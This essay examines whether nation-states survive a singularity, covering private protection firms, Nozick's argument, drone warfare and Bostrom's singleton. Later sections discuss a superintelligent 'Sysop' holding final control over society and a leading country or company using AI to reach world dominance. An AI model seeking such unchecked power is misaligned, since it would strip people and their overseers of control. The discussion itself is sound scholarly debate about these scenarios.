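The extropians, technological optimists who began organising in California in the late 1980s, went further, and many of them hoped that private law would replace government law. The role-playing game Eclipse Phase, set in a solar system recovering from a disastrous singularity, has a faction named after them, and players on its forum worked out how such a society might run. In *Extropian*, mwazaumoja started the discussion by asking who would make the final decision in a dispute between clients of two private courts.

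According to the players, each resident signs up with a protection company, and the contract lists the laws the resident must obey. If A strikes B and they use different companies, each side names an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators choose a third. Companies that frequently face each other in disputes agree on their panels in advance. Insurers charge reckless clients more, which partly replaces policing.

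Sandberg, who posts there as Arenamontanus, imagined one company that accepts AI systems as clients and another that runs a gated community and treats them as property. Fighting is expensive and both companies have reputations to keep, so if someone from the gated community mistreats one of the first company's AI clients, the companies go to arbitration and never have to agree on who is a person.

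Private law of this kind would make contracts more expensive to write. mwazaumoja, who had just sat the bar exam, pointed out that American commercial law supplies default terms. If a seller offers a hundred widgets and the buyer accepts but adds a delivery date, the law already has a rule for deciding what effect the date has. Without such defaults, the parties would have to write everything down. Machines that drafted contracts for almost nothing would remove most of that expense, but they would not settle who would forbid people to jam wireless signals, a question another player raised. A company can ban jamming in its own contracts, but the ban would not bind a jammer who hadn't signed one.

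In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) propose replacing the nation-state with the blockchain, a record that many computers hold and update by a common procedure, so that no single keeper can alter it. Programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, would carry out the terms of agreements. Hope and Ludlow date the nation-state to 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, and treat it as a technology only six years younger than Pascal's adding machine. They write that in Mexico, until a few years ago, a single notary's office kept the ownership record for a given property, and a bribe or a threat could change it. If thousands of computers held copies of the record, they argue, there would be nobody to bribe.

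They do not think people can live without governance. If nobody enforced ownership of a gold mine, whoever could seize it would control it. A private owner would need reliable records, fair judges and someone to enforce the judges' decisions. Blockchains can supply the records, and perhaps a way of choosing the judges, but they cannot remove armed squatters from the mine. A blockchain community with anything physical to protect would therefore need its own guards or a state to call on.

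### The 1997 predictions in 2026

Davidson and Rees-Mogg attached dates and numbers to some of their forecasts, and enough time has passed to check them.

| Forecast in 1997 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments' capacity to tax falls by 50–70% | Wrong so far. Rich countries still collect about a third of national income, much as they did then |
| By 2025 the online economy has many millions of participants, some worth over $10 billion | Right |
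| That economy has no taxes | Wrong. Governments tax online sales, wages and profits |
| Private digital money replaces government money, and only the poor suffer from inflation | Private digital money exists, but in 2022 inflation in many rich countries was the highest for about forty years |
| Governments cannot form a cartel to keep taxes up | Doubtful. More than 130 jurisdictions agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for large multinational companies, though with big exemptions since |
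| Competing jurisdictions multiply into the thousands | Wrong. The United Nations had 185 members then and has 193 now |
| Software agents do the work of secretaries, telephone operators and claims processors | Largely right |

They were better at forecasting the technology than its political effects. For example, they foresaw digital money more than a decade before Bitcoin. Yet Hope and Ludlow, who are sympathetic to it, put the value of all Bitcoin at less than a tenth of the roughly $11 trillion of gold above ground. That is under 0.3% of the world's wealth, which they estimate at $380 trillion. Most private digital coins that hold a steady value do so by promising to be worth one US dollar.

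The tax forecast failed because people still live somewhere and need physical goods such as housing and food. Encryption can hide a payment from an eavesdropper, but people eventually want to spend their money, and governments collect taxes through the employers, banks and shops that handle it. Bitcoin's ledger is also public, which gives investigators a permanent list of transactions. More than a hundred jurisdictions now send each other information about foreigners' bank accounts.

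Bennett's more moderate forecast in *Networking Nation-States* has held up better. He wrote that the state "cannot tax what it cannot see", but he expected technology to transform states without ending them. He thought the successful ones would tend to be small, cohesive and easy to leave, and would belong to larger associations. He doubted that Iceland, with 270,000 people, would be as secure or as prosperous outside NATO and the European Economic Area.

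A singularity could still revive the 1997 argument. A software mind that earned its living online and spent its income on computing time would fit the theory far better than any human taxpayer has, because it would have no employer, house or groceries through which a government could tax it. But a government could collect the tax from the data centre that supplied its computing.

### How protection firms could turn into a state

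The tax record shows that governments can still pay for themselves, but not that private protection would fail if people were free to try it. Nozick thought private protection would succeed so well that it would turn into a state. He made this argument in Part I of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) against anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard, who held that even a minimal state must violate people's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

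1. People have rights, but nobody owes them protection, so they hire protective associations.
2. When clients of different associations quarrel, the associations fight until one wins, or separate so that each controls its own area, or find that they are evenly matched and agree on a common court.
3. In each case one association, or one federation of them, comes to dominate an area. Disputes between its own clients are cheaper to settle, so more people join it.
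4. The dominant association forbids outsiders to enforce their rights by methods that put its clients at risk. It is now what Nozick called an ultra-minimal state, with a near-monopoly of force but no duty to anyone who hasn't paid.
5. It owes compensation to the outsiders whom the ban leaves at a disadvantage. The natural form of payment is free or cheap protection. Once it provides that, it is a minimal state.

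Nobody in Nozick's story sets out to found a state. He liked this feature and compared it to the way prices form in a market without anyone planning them.

Anyone who can afford protection could plausibly hire it, but some people would not bother, because a household that pays nothing is also safer when its neighbours' guards keep burglars off the street. Protective associations would have to tolerate these free riders or find a way to make them pay. The fighting in step 2 also need not produce a winner. Davidson and Rees-Mogg describe Somalia in the 1990s, where rival militias resumed their war when American forces left, and travellers in Mogadishu hired a carload of gunmen for about $100 a day. Somalia had many protective associations, but none became dominant.

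Roy Childs and Eric Mack raised the best-known objection to the common court in the 1970s. Nozick called the associations that agree on a court a single "unified federal judicial system", but they are still separate businesses that can compete on price and on the kind of protection they offer. A dozen firms with an appeals procedure may simply be an orderly market, with too much competition among them to count as a state.

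The objection also weakens step 3. If people quarrel at random, clients of an association with 10% of the population have 90% of their disputes with outsiders, while clients of one with 60% have 40%. If disputes with outsiders are expensive to settle, the larger association offers better value and keeps growing. But a common court is meant to make those disputes cheap. Once it works well, clients have little reason to move to the largest association, just as callers no longer needed the same telephone company as their friends after the companies connected their lines.

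Whether the network is a state then depends on what happens when a powerful member refuses to accept a ruling. If the other associations can jointly force it to obey, the network has final control over the use of force, and it is a state even if fifty firms belong to it. If they can't, peace lasts only as long as the strongest firms find it convenient. A boycott could plausibly enforce rulings without a state, because a firm that no court or insurer will deal with may lose its clients before anyone uses force. This would work best among firms of similar size, none of which could do without the others.

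The players in the Eclipse Phase thread disagreed about the same issue. One argued that the established arbitration companies would shut out newcomers and begin to make policy, until residents were complaining about the government again. Sandberg replied that this resembled Nozick's argument. He agreed that efficiency would favour merging the law companies, but he did not accept the step in which the monopoly extends its protection to people who don't want it, which he called "ethical hand-waving". He also suggested that the merger might never be completed. In a sufficiently diverse and fast-changing society, clients would have such different needs that many specialised companies could survive, and market segmentation would balance the economies of scale.

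Sandberg applied to law firms a trade-off that economists apply to countries, between sharing costs and satisfying different wants. He thought that his imagined society, full of altered humans and AIs, was as good a candidate as any, though perhaps not stable in the very long run. His point is convincing for contracts, insurance and family law, where two neighbours can live under different rules. It is less convincing for the use of force, because if two companies give opposite orders about the same locked door, only one can prevail.

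In steps 4 and 5, Nozick tried to show that the monopoly could be legitimate. He sorted outsiders by the risk they pose. The association may suppress reckless ones, must leave careful ones alone, and may stop those in between if it compensates them. This requires that a person's rights can be overridden with fair compensation. Later in the same book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Nozick treated a right over property as a right to decide what happens to it, and did not suggest that compensation would excuse taking it.

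This inconsistency matters less for predicting what would happen, because a dominant association would probably disarm its rivals whether or not it had a good argument for doing so. Whether it would compensate them properly is more doubtful, since it would judge for itself how much it owed, and they would have nobody to appeal to. It would also have no competitors to hold down its prices, and Nozick described no constitution or elections that might do so. The association would be run like a company, with a board, shareholders and clients. It would be a state, because it would claim the final say on force, but nobody would call it a nation-state.

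### Minds with no fixed location

Nozick's argument does not depend on land. A protective association needs a near-monopoly of force over either a territory or a set of people. That set could include software, though several steps of the argument would then work differently.

Associations whose clients are software would find it harder to separate. Two human associations can keep the peace by taking one valley each, but software clients of both might be running on the same machine, so the associations would have to fight or agree on a common court. Clients could also switch associations in a fraction of a second. This would make it easier for new associations to win clients, but it could also turn a small lead into a monopoly within a day as everyone rushed to the largest one.

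Threats would change too. Davidson and Rees-Mogg imagined software agents that could retaliate on their owner's behalf after the owner's death. In the forum thread that mwazaumoja began, Sandberg remarked that anyone who stored their backup copies in the same polity where they lived deserved what they got. A mind with copies in several places has less reason to fear murder, and so less need of a protector, but it has to worry about its copies being stolen. A kidnapper could run, question or torture a stolen copy on a private computer without anyone outside knowing. Protection against that would have to reach every machine on which the copy might run, which calls for an association with very wide powers.

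An association would also have to decide which minds are persons and how to count them as clients. If a mind pays for one subscription and makes a million copies of itself, the association may have gained one client or a million. Sandberg called the arrangement in his example a free market for personhood, and another player answered that an AI without much money would have little choice in it. Nozick's principle of compensation would not help such an AI if the dominant association regarded it as property, because the association could disarm it without compensating it.

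Software that can move between computers still needs hardware in some physical place. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg described a calculation that uploaded humanity could live indefinitely on a computer powered by solar panels over part of the Sahara, "a little black square on a continent". Such a population would be easy to surround, and whoever controlled the power supply could give orders to all of it. Lane's natural monopoly on land would apply to the site even if its inhabitants freely chose their courts. They could spread across many sites to avoid depending on one, but would then need enforceable agreements with many hosts.

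### Drones and the value of territory

The 1997 argument had two halves, encryption and cheap violence. Stephen Sims, a political scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, thinks AI-guided drones now provide something like the second. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (Sims, 2026) relies most on evidence from a pair of attacks in June 2025.

On 1 June, Ukraine struck Russian bombers as far away as Siberia with drones smuggled into Russia in cargo trucks. Ukrainians had trained the drones' software on photographs of a retired Tu-95 bomber in an aviation museum to recognise the aircraft and find weak points such as the fuel tanks in the wings. The drones flew by themselves at first, and then human pilots took over. On 13 June, Israel launched explosive quadcopters from inside Iran at targets it had selected with the help of AI. They destroyed radars and missile sites just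 before Israel's bombing campaign began.

Sims concludes that territory no longer protects a state as it used to. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz considered territorial depth one of the defender's main advantages, because an invading army weakens as it advances. Napoleon lost his army this way in Russia. An attacker who can put a weapon in an ordinary shipping container does not have to advance. Sims argues that if individuals and small groups can do the same, a state's monopoly of force begins to collapse, because it rests partly on a promise to keep people safe.

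In his New Atlantis essay, he expects weak states to lose control of large regions to companies or warlords. He thinks states in Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia have the means to adapt, each becoming what he calls an AI Leviathan. These states would register and track everyone inside their borders, scan communications for signs of discontent and act before violence starts. He compares them to the Catholic Church after the Reformation, which ruled over a smaller part of Europe but became more centralised and purposeful.

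The two attacks are good evidence that distance from the front protects bombers and radars less than it used to, but weak evidence about private groups. Both attackers were states with capable intelligence services, and Israel needed an air force to exploit the gap it had made. Neither Russia nor Iran lost control of its territory, and Sims himself says that the Ukrainian strike did not change the fighting at the front.

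His precedent for rule by companies is the Hudson's Bay Company, a fur-trading business to which the English Crown granted much of what is now Canada. It was state-like in that it raised militias, enforced laws and negotiated with Indigenous peoples. Its history also partly resembles Nozick's story. The rival North West Company competed with it for furs and then fought it, and a clash at Seven Oaks in 1816 left about twenty people dead. The two companies merged in 1821, but under pressure from the British government, which had the final say all along. About fifty years later the company gave up its territory, which passed to Canada. Private government lasted there while the land was remote and no state wanted to run it directly.

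### Whether cheap attack favours small units

It is uncertain whether cheap weapons would help the weak. An author writing for the Hoover Institution predicted that affordable long-range autonomous weapons would give insurgents capabilities that only wealthy states used to have. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) describes state and non-state groups racing to mass-produce drones, and leaves open whether the weapons help defenders or attackers more. In Alesina and Spolaore's model of conflict, a general fall in the price of weapons changes nobody's relative position. However, the model does not distinguish attack from defence, and drones may have made attack much cheaper than defence.

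What follows for the size of political units depends on how people defend themselves. Suppose that defence has a fixed cost $F$, as warning systems and research do, and a cost $v$ for guarding each member. A unit with $n$ members then pays

$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

per head. If $F$ is $1 billion and $v$ is $100, a country of ten million pays $200 each and a village of a thousand pays just over $1 million each. New kinds of attack that raise $F$ therefore favour large units, or small ones that can join an alliance, as Iceland does. If they raise only $v$, because every building needs its own nets and guards, people pay the extra whatever the size of their country.

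The fighting so far suggests that effective warfare has high costs that many people must share. According to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), effective drone warfare needs advanced AI and industries that respond quickly to what combat units report. A small group can buy last year's drones, but it will struggle to keep up with an enemy that redesigns its drones every few weeks. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues from history that in existential wars between technological equals, each side escalates until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome.

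That last advantage of size may not survive full automation. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes an assault near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024, in which ground robots and aerial drones overran Russian positions with no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield. Soldiers still piloted the machines remotely. If software replaced the pilots, military strength would depend heavily on industrial capacity and little on population. Severini expects power to shift from citizens to firms. A small but highly automated unit could then be formidable if it could keep its factories supplied.

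There may also be attacks that no affordable defence can stop. Potential victims could then only hide, keep moving or deter attackers by threatening revenge. Small groups are better at hiding, which is the best argument for Davidson and Rees-Mogg's view. Deterrence works only if the victim can tell who was responsible, and a truck with false papers is meant to prevent that. If a government cannot identify attackers after an attack, it has a strong motive to watch everybody beforehand. Cheap attacks could therefore lead to the surveillance that Sims predicts, which would require a large organisation to run.

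The same reasoning applies to Nozick's protective associations. Belonging to a big association loses much of its advantage when associations use a common court, but size matters again when they face a common enemy. Fifty firms that need a single warning network have to share its cost, decide when to act on its warnings and stop any member from selling its secrets. They may end up with a joint command even if they never merge their courts. If outside threats are mild, private protection could therefore last without turning into a state, but it would be much less stable if they are severe.

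Distance could keep conflicts mild. Sandberg argues in the interview that communities in space become safer as they spread out. A missile fired at somebody near Mars might take months to arrive, and the target could move. A habitat that changed its speed by just one metre per second would be roughly 8,000 kilometres from its expected position after three months, although a missile that could see and steer would follow it. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. He expects the balance between safety and danger to change more than once as the scale increases. Better engines might bring a whole solar system within easy reach, and he thinks rivals would find it hard to share one. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe would keep enemies apart.

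If he is right, small independent communities have their best chance far from Earth and from each other, and people near Earth would still need large defensive organisations. But distance also protects dangerous communities, because outsiders can't inspect a settlement that is too remote to attack. This strengthens Yudkowsky's objection to Sandberg's federation.

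## A single world authority and what it would leave to states

An authority that could overrule every settlement, however remote, would answer Yudkowsky's objection to Sandberg's federation. It would also end the independence of every state. Bostrom thinks such an authority will probably arise, but his idea of it allows a great deal of self-government.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as having a single decision-making agency at the top, with at least two powers. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

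Many kinds of agency could fit this definition. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it can dominate the world. In a 1998 email, he had already explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that the concept does not specify its goals, which could include letting everyone pursue their own aims without coercion.

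He also counts some cases that hardly look like an authority. A moral code might include a rule that its followers favour one another, which would give everyone else an incentive to adopt it. Or all advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values, and the "agency" would then be those values together with the people who held them. This stretches the word a long way. But if everyone wanted the same things, the premise that members differ would be false, and states would lose one of their purposes without being conquered.

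A world government is a narrower idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as the union of all humankind under one common political authority. It quotes the legal scholar Richard Falk's list of minimum features: compulsory third-party settlement of disputes, disarmament of states, a global legislature with enforcement powers, and some central leadership. A government with all of these would still not be a singleton if rebels could overthrow it or if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth. A machine that enforced a few security rules, and that people hardly noticed in daily life, would be a singleton but would not much resemble a government.

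A hegemon is the leading state among several. It has no final authority over the others, and its lead can pass to another. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* names the Dutch in the seventeenth century, the British in the nineteenth and the United States in the twentieth, none of which turned the other leading states into provinces of an empire. A superstate has final authority over the states beneath it, but it is a singleton only if it covers everyone and can defeat every challenge.

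### The trend towards larger units

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he considers the hypothesis "more likely true than not". His first reason is that political units have grown larger over history. People lived in bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation-states, and now they also have regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it will end with a single unit.

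The anthropologist Robert Carneiro drew the same conclusion from a rough count in *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a lecture published in 2005. He estimated that the world had about half a million autonomous political units around 1500 BC, most of them villages, and 193 in his own time. On those figures, the number has halved about every 310 years. At that rate, only one state would remain around the year 4350.

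*More People and Yet Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) describes a similar decline in the number of states over 5,000 years. The combined estimate in their book, *More People, Fewer States*, is a single world state by about 4600. They warn that projections are not predictions, and that a hundred years has often been enough to transform the number and size of states. The number rose over the most recent hundred years. Because the trend can reverse for that long, it is very weak evidence of what would happen during a singularity, which might take years or decades.

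Carneiro's explanation of the trend also suggests that it might stop where the losers of a war can move away. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose village of about 145 people governed itself. Villages in Amazonia fought each other, but good land was plentiful, so the losers could settle elsewhere. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys between deserts, with mountains at one end and the sea at the other. Losers there had to stay and submit, and conquest merged the villages into chiefdoms and then kingdoms.

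On this theory, war produces larger political units where the defeated have nowhere to go. Earth is now more like Peru, since states claim nearly all its land. But if a defeated community could leave for an unclaimed asteroid, the solar system would be more like Amazonia. The trend could therefore lead to one authority on Earth and then weaken as people spread into space.

### Coordination and surveillance

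Bostrom's next reason is that some problems may be unsolvable while the highest level of decision-making is split among many independent agencies. His examples include arms races and a race to colonise space, which Hanson had modelled, that would use up resources everyone could have shared. Competition might also favour minds that reproduce quickly but whose lives contain nothing that people today would value. Support for a singleton might grow as such problems became more serious, especially after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

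Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist, goes further, arguing that a world state is inevitable, partly because modern weapons leave states as vulnerable to each other as individuals were in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where no government keeps the peace. Hobbes himself did not think states had to submit to a common government as individuals did. He reasoned that a state protects its subjects' work even when it has hostile neighbours, so life among many states is less miserable than life without any.

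States can also sometimes coordinate without a central authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne-Marie Slaughter would rely on networks of judges, regulators and police forces from different countries, and Daniel Deudney on arrangements by which states restrain one another. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* also argues that the world can solve its problems without a world government, and adds that nobody could escape a bad one by moving abroad.

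Such networks work best when members gain little by cheating and others can detect it in time. They are less convincing against a weapon that could do irreversible harm if one defector used it once. But a world authority may not emerge even if it is needed. Neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations ever gained the ability to coerce a great power. Rousseau thought a federation of Europe would be entirely rational, but that only a revolution could establish it, and that the revolution might do more harm than the federation would prevent.

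Bostrom's third reason is technological. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and perhaps mind control could help a singleton form, and might then allow it to last forever by stopping every challenge before it began. But he points out that as more of life and the economy moves online, encryption may make it harder to build the kind of singleton that relies on strong central control.

Encryption would probably help more before a singleton formed than after. It can hide a conspiracy's messages from a distant government, but an authority that controlled the computers at both ends could read them there. A better objection is that surveillance helps every government. If each state could detect subversion within its borders, conquest from inside would become harder everywhere, and the same technology could preserve two hundred states as easily as a single world authority.

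### How a lead could grow

The remaining reason is that someone might get far enough ahead to stop everyone else from catching up. Whether a small lead could become that large depends on the kind of growth.

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and after a century of equal growth it would still be eight times the size. But if machines can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Growth might then speed up as the economy expands. A simple version of this is

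$$\frac{dY}{dt} = Y^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - Y_0 t},$$

where $Y$ is output and $Y_0$ is its starting value. The growth rate, $\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt}$, is now equal to $Y$ itself, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose that one country starts at 1.2 and another at 1.0.

| Time $t$ | Leader | Follower | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 55% |
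| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 0.83 | 300 | 5.9 | 98% |

The follower stays one sixth of a time unit behind the leader throughout, reaching an output of 30 at about $t = 0.97$. The gap in size widens faster and faster because more and more growth happens within that fixed delay. If growth stopped at some physical limit, the follower would reach the same limit one sixth of a unit after the leader. The leader's dominance would be temporary unless the leader used that interval to make it permanent.

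The equation also assumes that the two countries do not trade, copy each other's ideas, run short of resources or go to war. The leader's output would become infinite at $t = 5/6$ (about 0.83), so the equation has to fail before then.

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) relaxes some of these assumptions. Davidson sets military action aside and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

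Because countries trade, the relevant unit is a trading bloc rather than a single country. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, their 75% would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. An eightfold increase in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73%. The increase has to apply to the ratio because a 25% share cannot itself grow eightfold.

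No country can make everything it needs. Chip production, for example, relies on specialised machines and skills from several countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But a country that produced more than half of the world's output would still do so afterwards, and if its economy could double in weeks, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

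He takes the copying of technology most seriously. Countries behind the frontier can imitate what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also earn the most by selling their systems abroad. If an American system taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, both the robots and the means of making more would be in Germany. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make.

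Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, and so might an alliance of democracies that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind. Members of such an alliance would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

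A country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after others had copied all its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources.

He also considers a single company that has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of machinery that can double every month. It would finish with $512 trillion of machinery, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. He would bet against this because he expects machinery to take about a year to double at first, but he later revised the essay to say that the scenario was more plausible than he had thought.

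In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter thought Davidson had overestimated how much other countries could gain by copying the leader's technology. The commenter argued that if this technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal while human engineers elsewhere reverse-engineered it at normal speed, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress, and each copied product would be obsolete before anyone could make it. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, perhaps bought from competing companies in the leading country. Their disagreement is therefore largely about who would have access to the best systems during the leader's head start, which is a question about the concentration of computing as much as about growth.

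Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a different objection in the same discussion. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. An economic lead would allow domination only if it also produced a way to destroy or block those weapons, or to survive their use. Another participant answered that a large enough lead would eventually provide one, perhaps by letting the leader move most of its industry off the Earth. Until then, rivals who expected to be permanently subordinated would have a strong reason to sabotage the leader's data centres. A lead in output could therefore plausibly produce a singleton, but rivals would have both the motive and the opportunity to prevent it.

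### The debate about the Sysop

Even if somebody won such a lead, it is unclear whether one agency could guard a society of superhuman minds. Members of the extropian discussion list argued about this in 2001 and 2002. They called the agency the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. The Sysop would be a friendly superintelligence that controlled the physical basis of everyone's life and prevented anyone from harming another person without that person's consent.

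In August 2001, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute asked what stable state was possible, other than a Sysop or universal death, once individuals had their own nanotechnology and AI. Sandberg replied that "stable states are dead states." He preferred a society that kept growing and changing, in which disasters happened but countermeasures also emerged.

Sandberg gave two reasons why a guardian would fail, one of them from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Sandberg thought some threats would probably be undecidable in a similar way, so that no finite amount of computing could determine whether they were dangerous. The guardian would have to either allow some of these risks or limit everybody to a small range of technologies it could check.

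His other reason was an old argument against enlightened despots, that they need accurate information about what everyone wants. A guardian AI would have to process about as much information as the whole society it watched. That would make it a large part of the society, and it would need watching too. Whenever the rest of society became more complex, the guardian would have to grow, until society either stopped growing or spent most of its resources on monitoring itself.

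Atkins answered that the Sysop could simulate anything it met to find out what it would do. The Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex entity in its domain, and once it had examined something, it could store the answer as a "recipe". It could also place copies of itself wherever they were needed. Atkins compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things from happening but does not limit what people build on top of it. He expected the Sysop to be a stable overhead, like electricity or government today.

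Simulation does not solve the problem of undecidability, because running a program for a year shows only what it does in that year, not whether it will become dangerous in the next. But the guardian may not need to know that in advance if it can step in when the program starts to do something harmful. When the two men discussed the amount of information, they were partly talking about different quantities. Atkins was right that a guardian need not be cleverer than everyone put together, but it would still have to watch all of them, and stored recipes would help least in a society that kept inventing new things.

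In May 2002, Eugen Leitl tried to estimate the resources a single authority would need. He assumed that a mature civilisation would use every atom and every joule. Each mind would need its own warden, cleverer than the mind it guarded. Because actions can have consequences years later, each warden would have to model the world and try out many possible futures before allowing an action. He concluded that the guardian could hardly use much less than 90% of all resources, and that it would also slow everyone else down.

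Yudkowsky rejected the premise that a guardian must predict the future. It would only have to notice when someone was about to interfere with another person's property, and refuse. He then argued that even Leitl's figure would not matter much. If the solar system could store $10^{52}$ bytes, a 90% overhead would leave $10^{51}$ for its citizens, and this would feel more like a cost of 2%. (The exponent falls from 52 to 51, which is about 2%.)

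Yudkowsky's first point greatly reduces the guardian's work, but it also means people are protected from fewer things. A guardian that blocks only direct interference will miss a slow scheme made up entirely of permitted steps. His second point treats wealth on a logarithmic scale, which may be a fair description of how citizens would feel about it but a poor one of a contest between societies. A rival society with no guardian would have ten times as much to spend on weapons, so a Sysop that used so many resources would be safe only if it had no rivals. But Yudkowsky pointed out that people without a guardian would have to defend themselves every minute of the day, which also takes a lot of resources.

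The participants disagreed even about what kind of thing the Sysop was. Leitl called it a despot. In December 2001, Yudkowsky had objected to such terms because they suggest human chiefs, who use power for their own ends. He mentioned Gordon Worley's variant, the Unix scenario, in which the rules operate like laws of nature, with no conscious mind enforcing them. He also presented the Sysop as a prediction about what a friendly superintelligence might choose, not a plan anyone had adopted. In the discussion, it served to show that the danger of war between superhuman minds had at least one conceivable solution.

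### Weapons and the case for necessity

Atkins's worry about dangerous technology in everybody's hands later became a full argument for a singleton in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019). Torres argues that technologies with both peaceful and military uses are giving small groups and individuals a new power to attack. Some scholars have proposed that states respond by watching all their citizens, but Torres argues that the same technologies also weaken the state's ability to enforce the law, so governments may lose the power to do this just when they most need it. From today's perspective, Torres sees only one plausible escape, which is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and based on a new social contract.

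The argument depends heavily on the claim that states would lose control. Sims, whose evidence on drones is more recent, expects weak states to lose control but strong ones to adapt and become more intrusive. If he is right, a world of heavily policed states is a third possibility besides collapse and a singleton. A superintelligence friendly enough to run the world might also be available to ordinary governments, which could use it to find weapons and improve their defences. Torres has a better case if one successful attack could kill everyone, because a single poorly run state would then endanger all the rest, and no arrangement among many states could guarantee that none would fail.

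If people left the Earth, a singleton there would not permanently settle whether nation-states survive. In an earlier article on the colonisation of space, Torres argued that no authority could keep the peace between the stars. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out Torres's three reasons. Colonists would evolve or redesign themselves into different species that might not understand each other. Distance would prevent common institutions and interrupt communication. Weapons might become so destructive that deterrence would not work. Torres concluded that humanity should put off colonisation for as long as possible.

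Danaher replies that isolation should make conflict less likely, since people fight when they want the same resources and have little reason to care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, calls the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed". Danaher's point is persuasive as long as nobody can attack over such distances. If somebody can, the distance keeps potential victims from knowing what their neighbours intend, and fear alone might start a war.

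### Distance and delay

Even within the solar system, news can take minutes or hours to reach a central authority. Leitl noted that copies of a guardian spread over such distances could never be fully synchronised. In the past, better communications enlarged the area that one government could rule. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) finds that the largest empires grew in three phases that reflect changes in the speed of messages. Messages now travel at close to the speed of light, the upper limit, so no further gain of that kind is possible.

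Delays would seem longer to faster minds. A signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to travel over the Earth's surface to the opposite side. To a mind that ran a million times faster than a human one, as Vinge imagined, that would seem like about 19 hours. A signal to Mars takes three minutes when the planet is at its closest, which would seem like nearly six years. Mars would be harder for a central authority made up of such minds to supervise than the American colonies were for Spain.

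A singleton could avoid the signal delay by sending copies of itself to govern locally, as Atkins suggested. The copies would not need orders if they all kept the same goals. But they would be a single agency only as long as none of them changed, and the centre would not learn of a change until the signal arrived. Bostrom's definition allows for several singletons in the universe only if they are too far apart to affect one another, so a singleton would have to control emigration or make sure that every new colony remained loyal.

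### Self-government under a singleton

By definition, a singleton has the final say, so nobody else is sovereign. It need not make every decision, however. Bostrom says that it could contain an enormous variety of agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

Bostrom also gives a reason for a single world authority, or singleton, to keep states. When one country among many adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to better examples abroad. A singleton has no neighbours to correct it, so if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. Bostrom therefore suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies. Some would try things the others had not, and the singleton could learn from the results.

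The economics of country size also suggests that there might be more self-governing communities under a singleton than there were independent states before it. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, the threat of war pushes people into larger countries. An authority that prevented war would remove that pressure. It could also supply the standard terms on which small units deal with each other.

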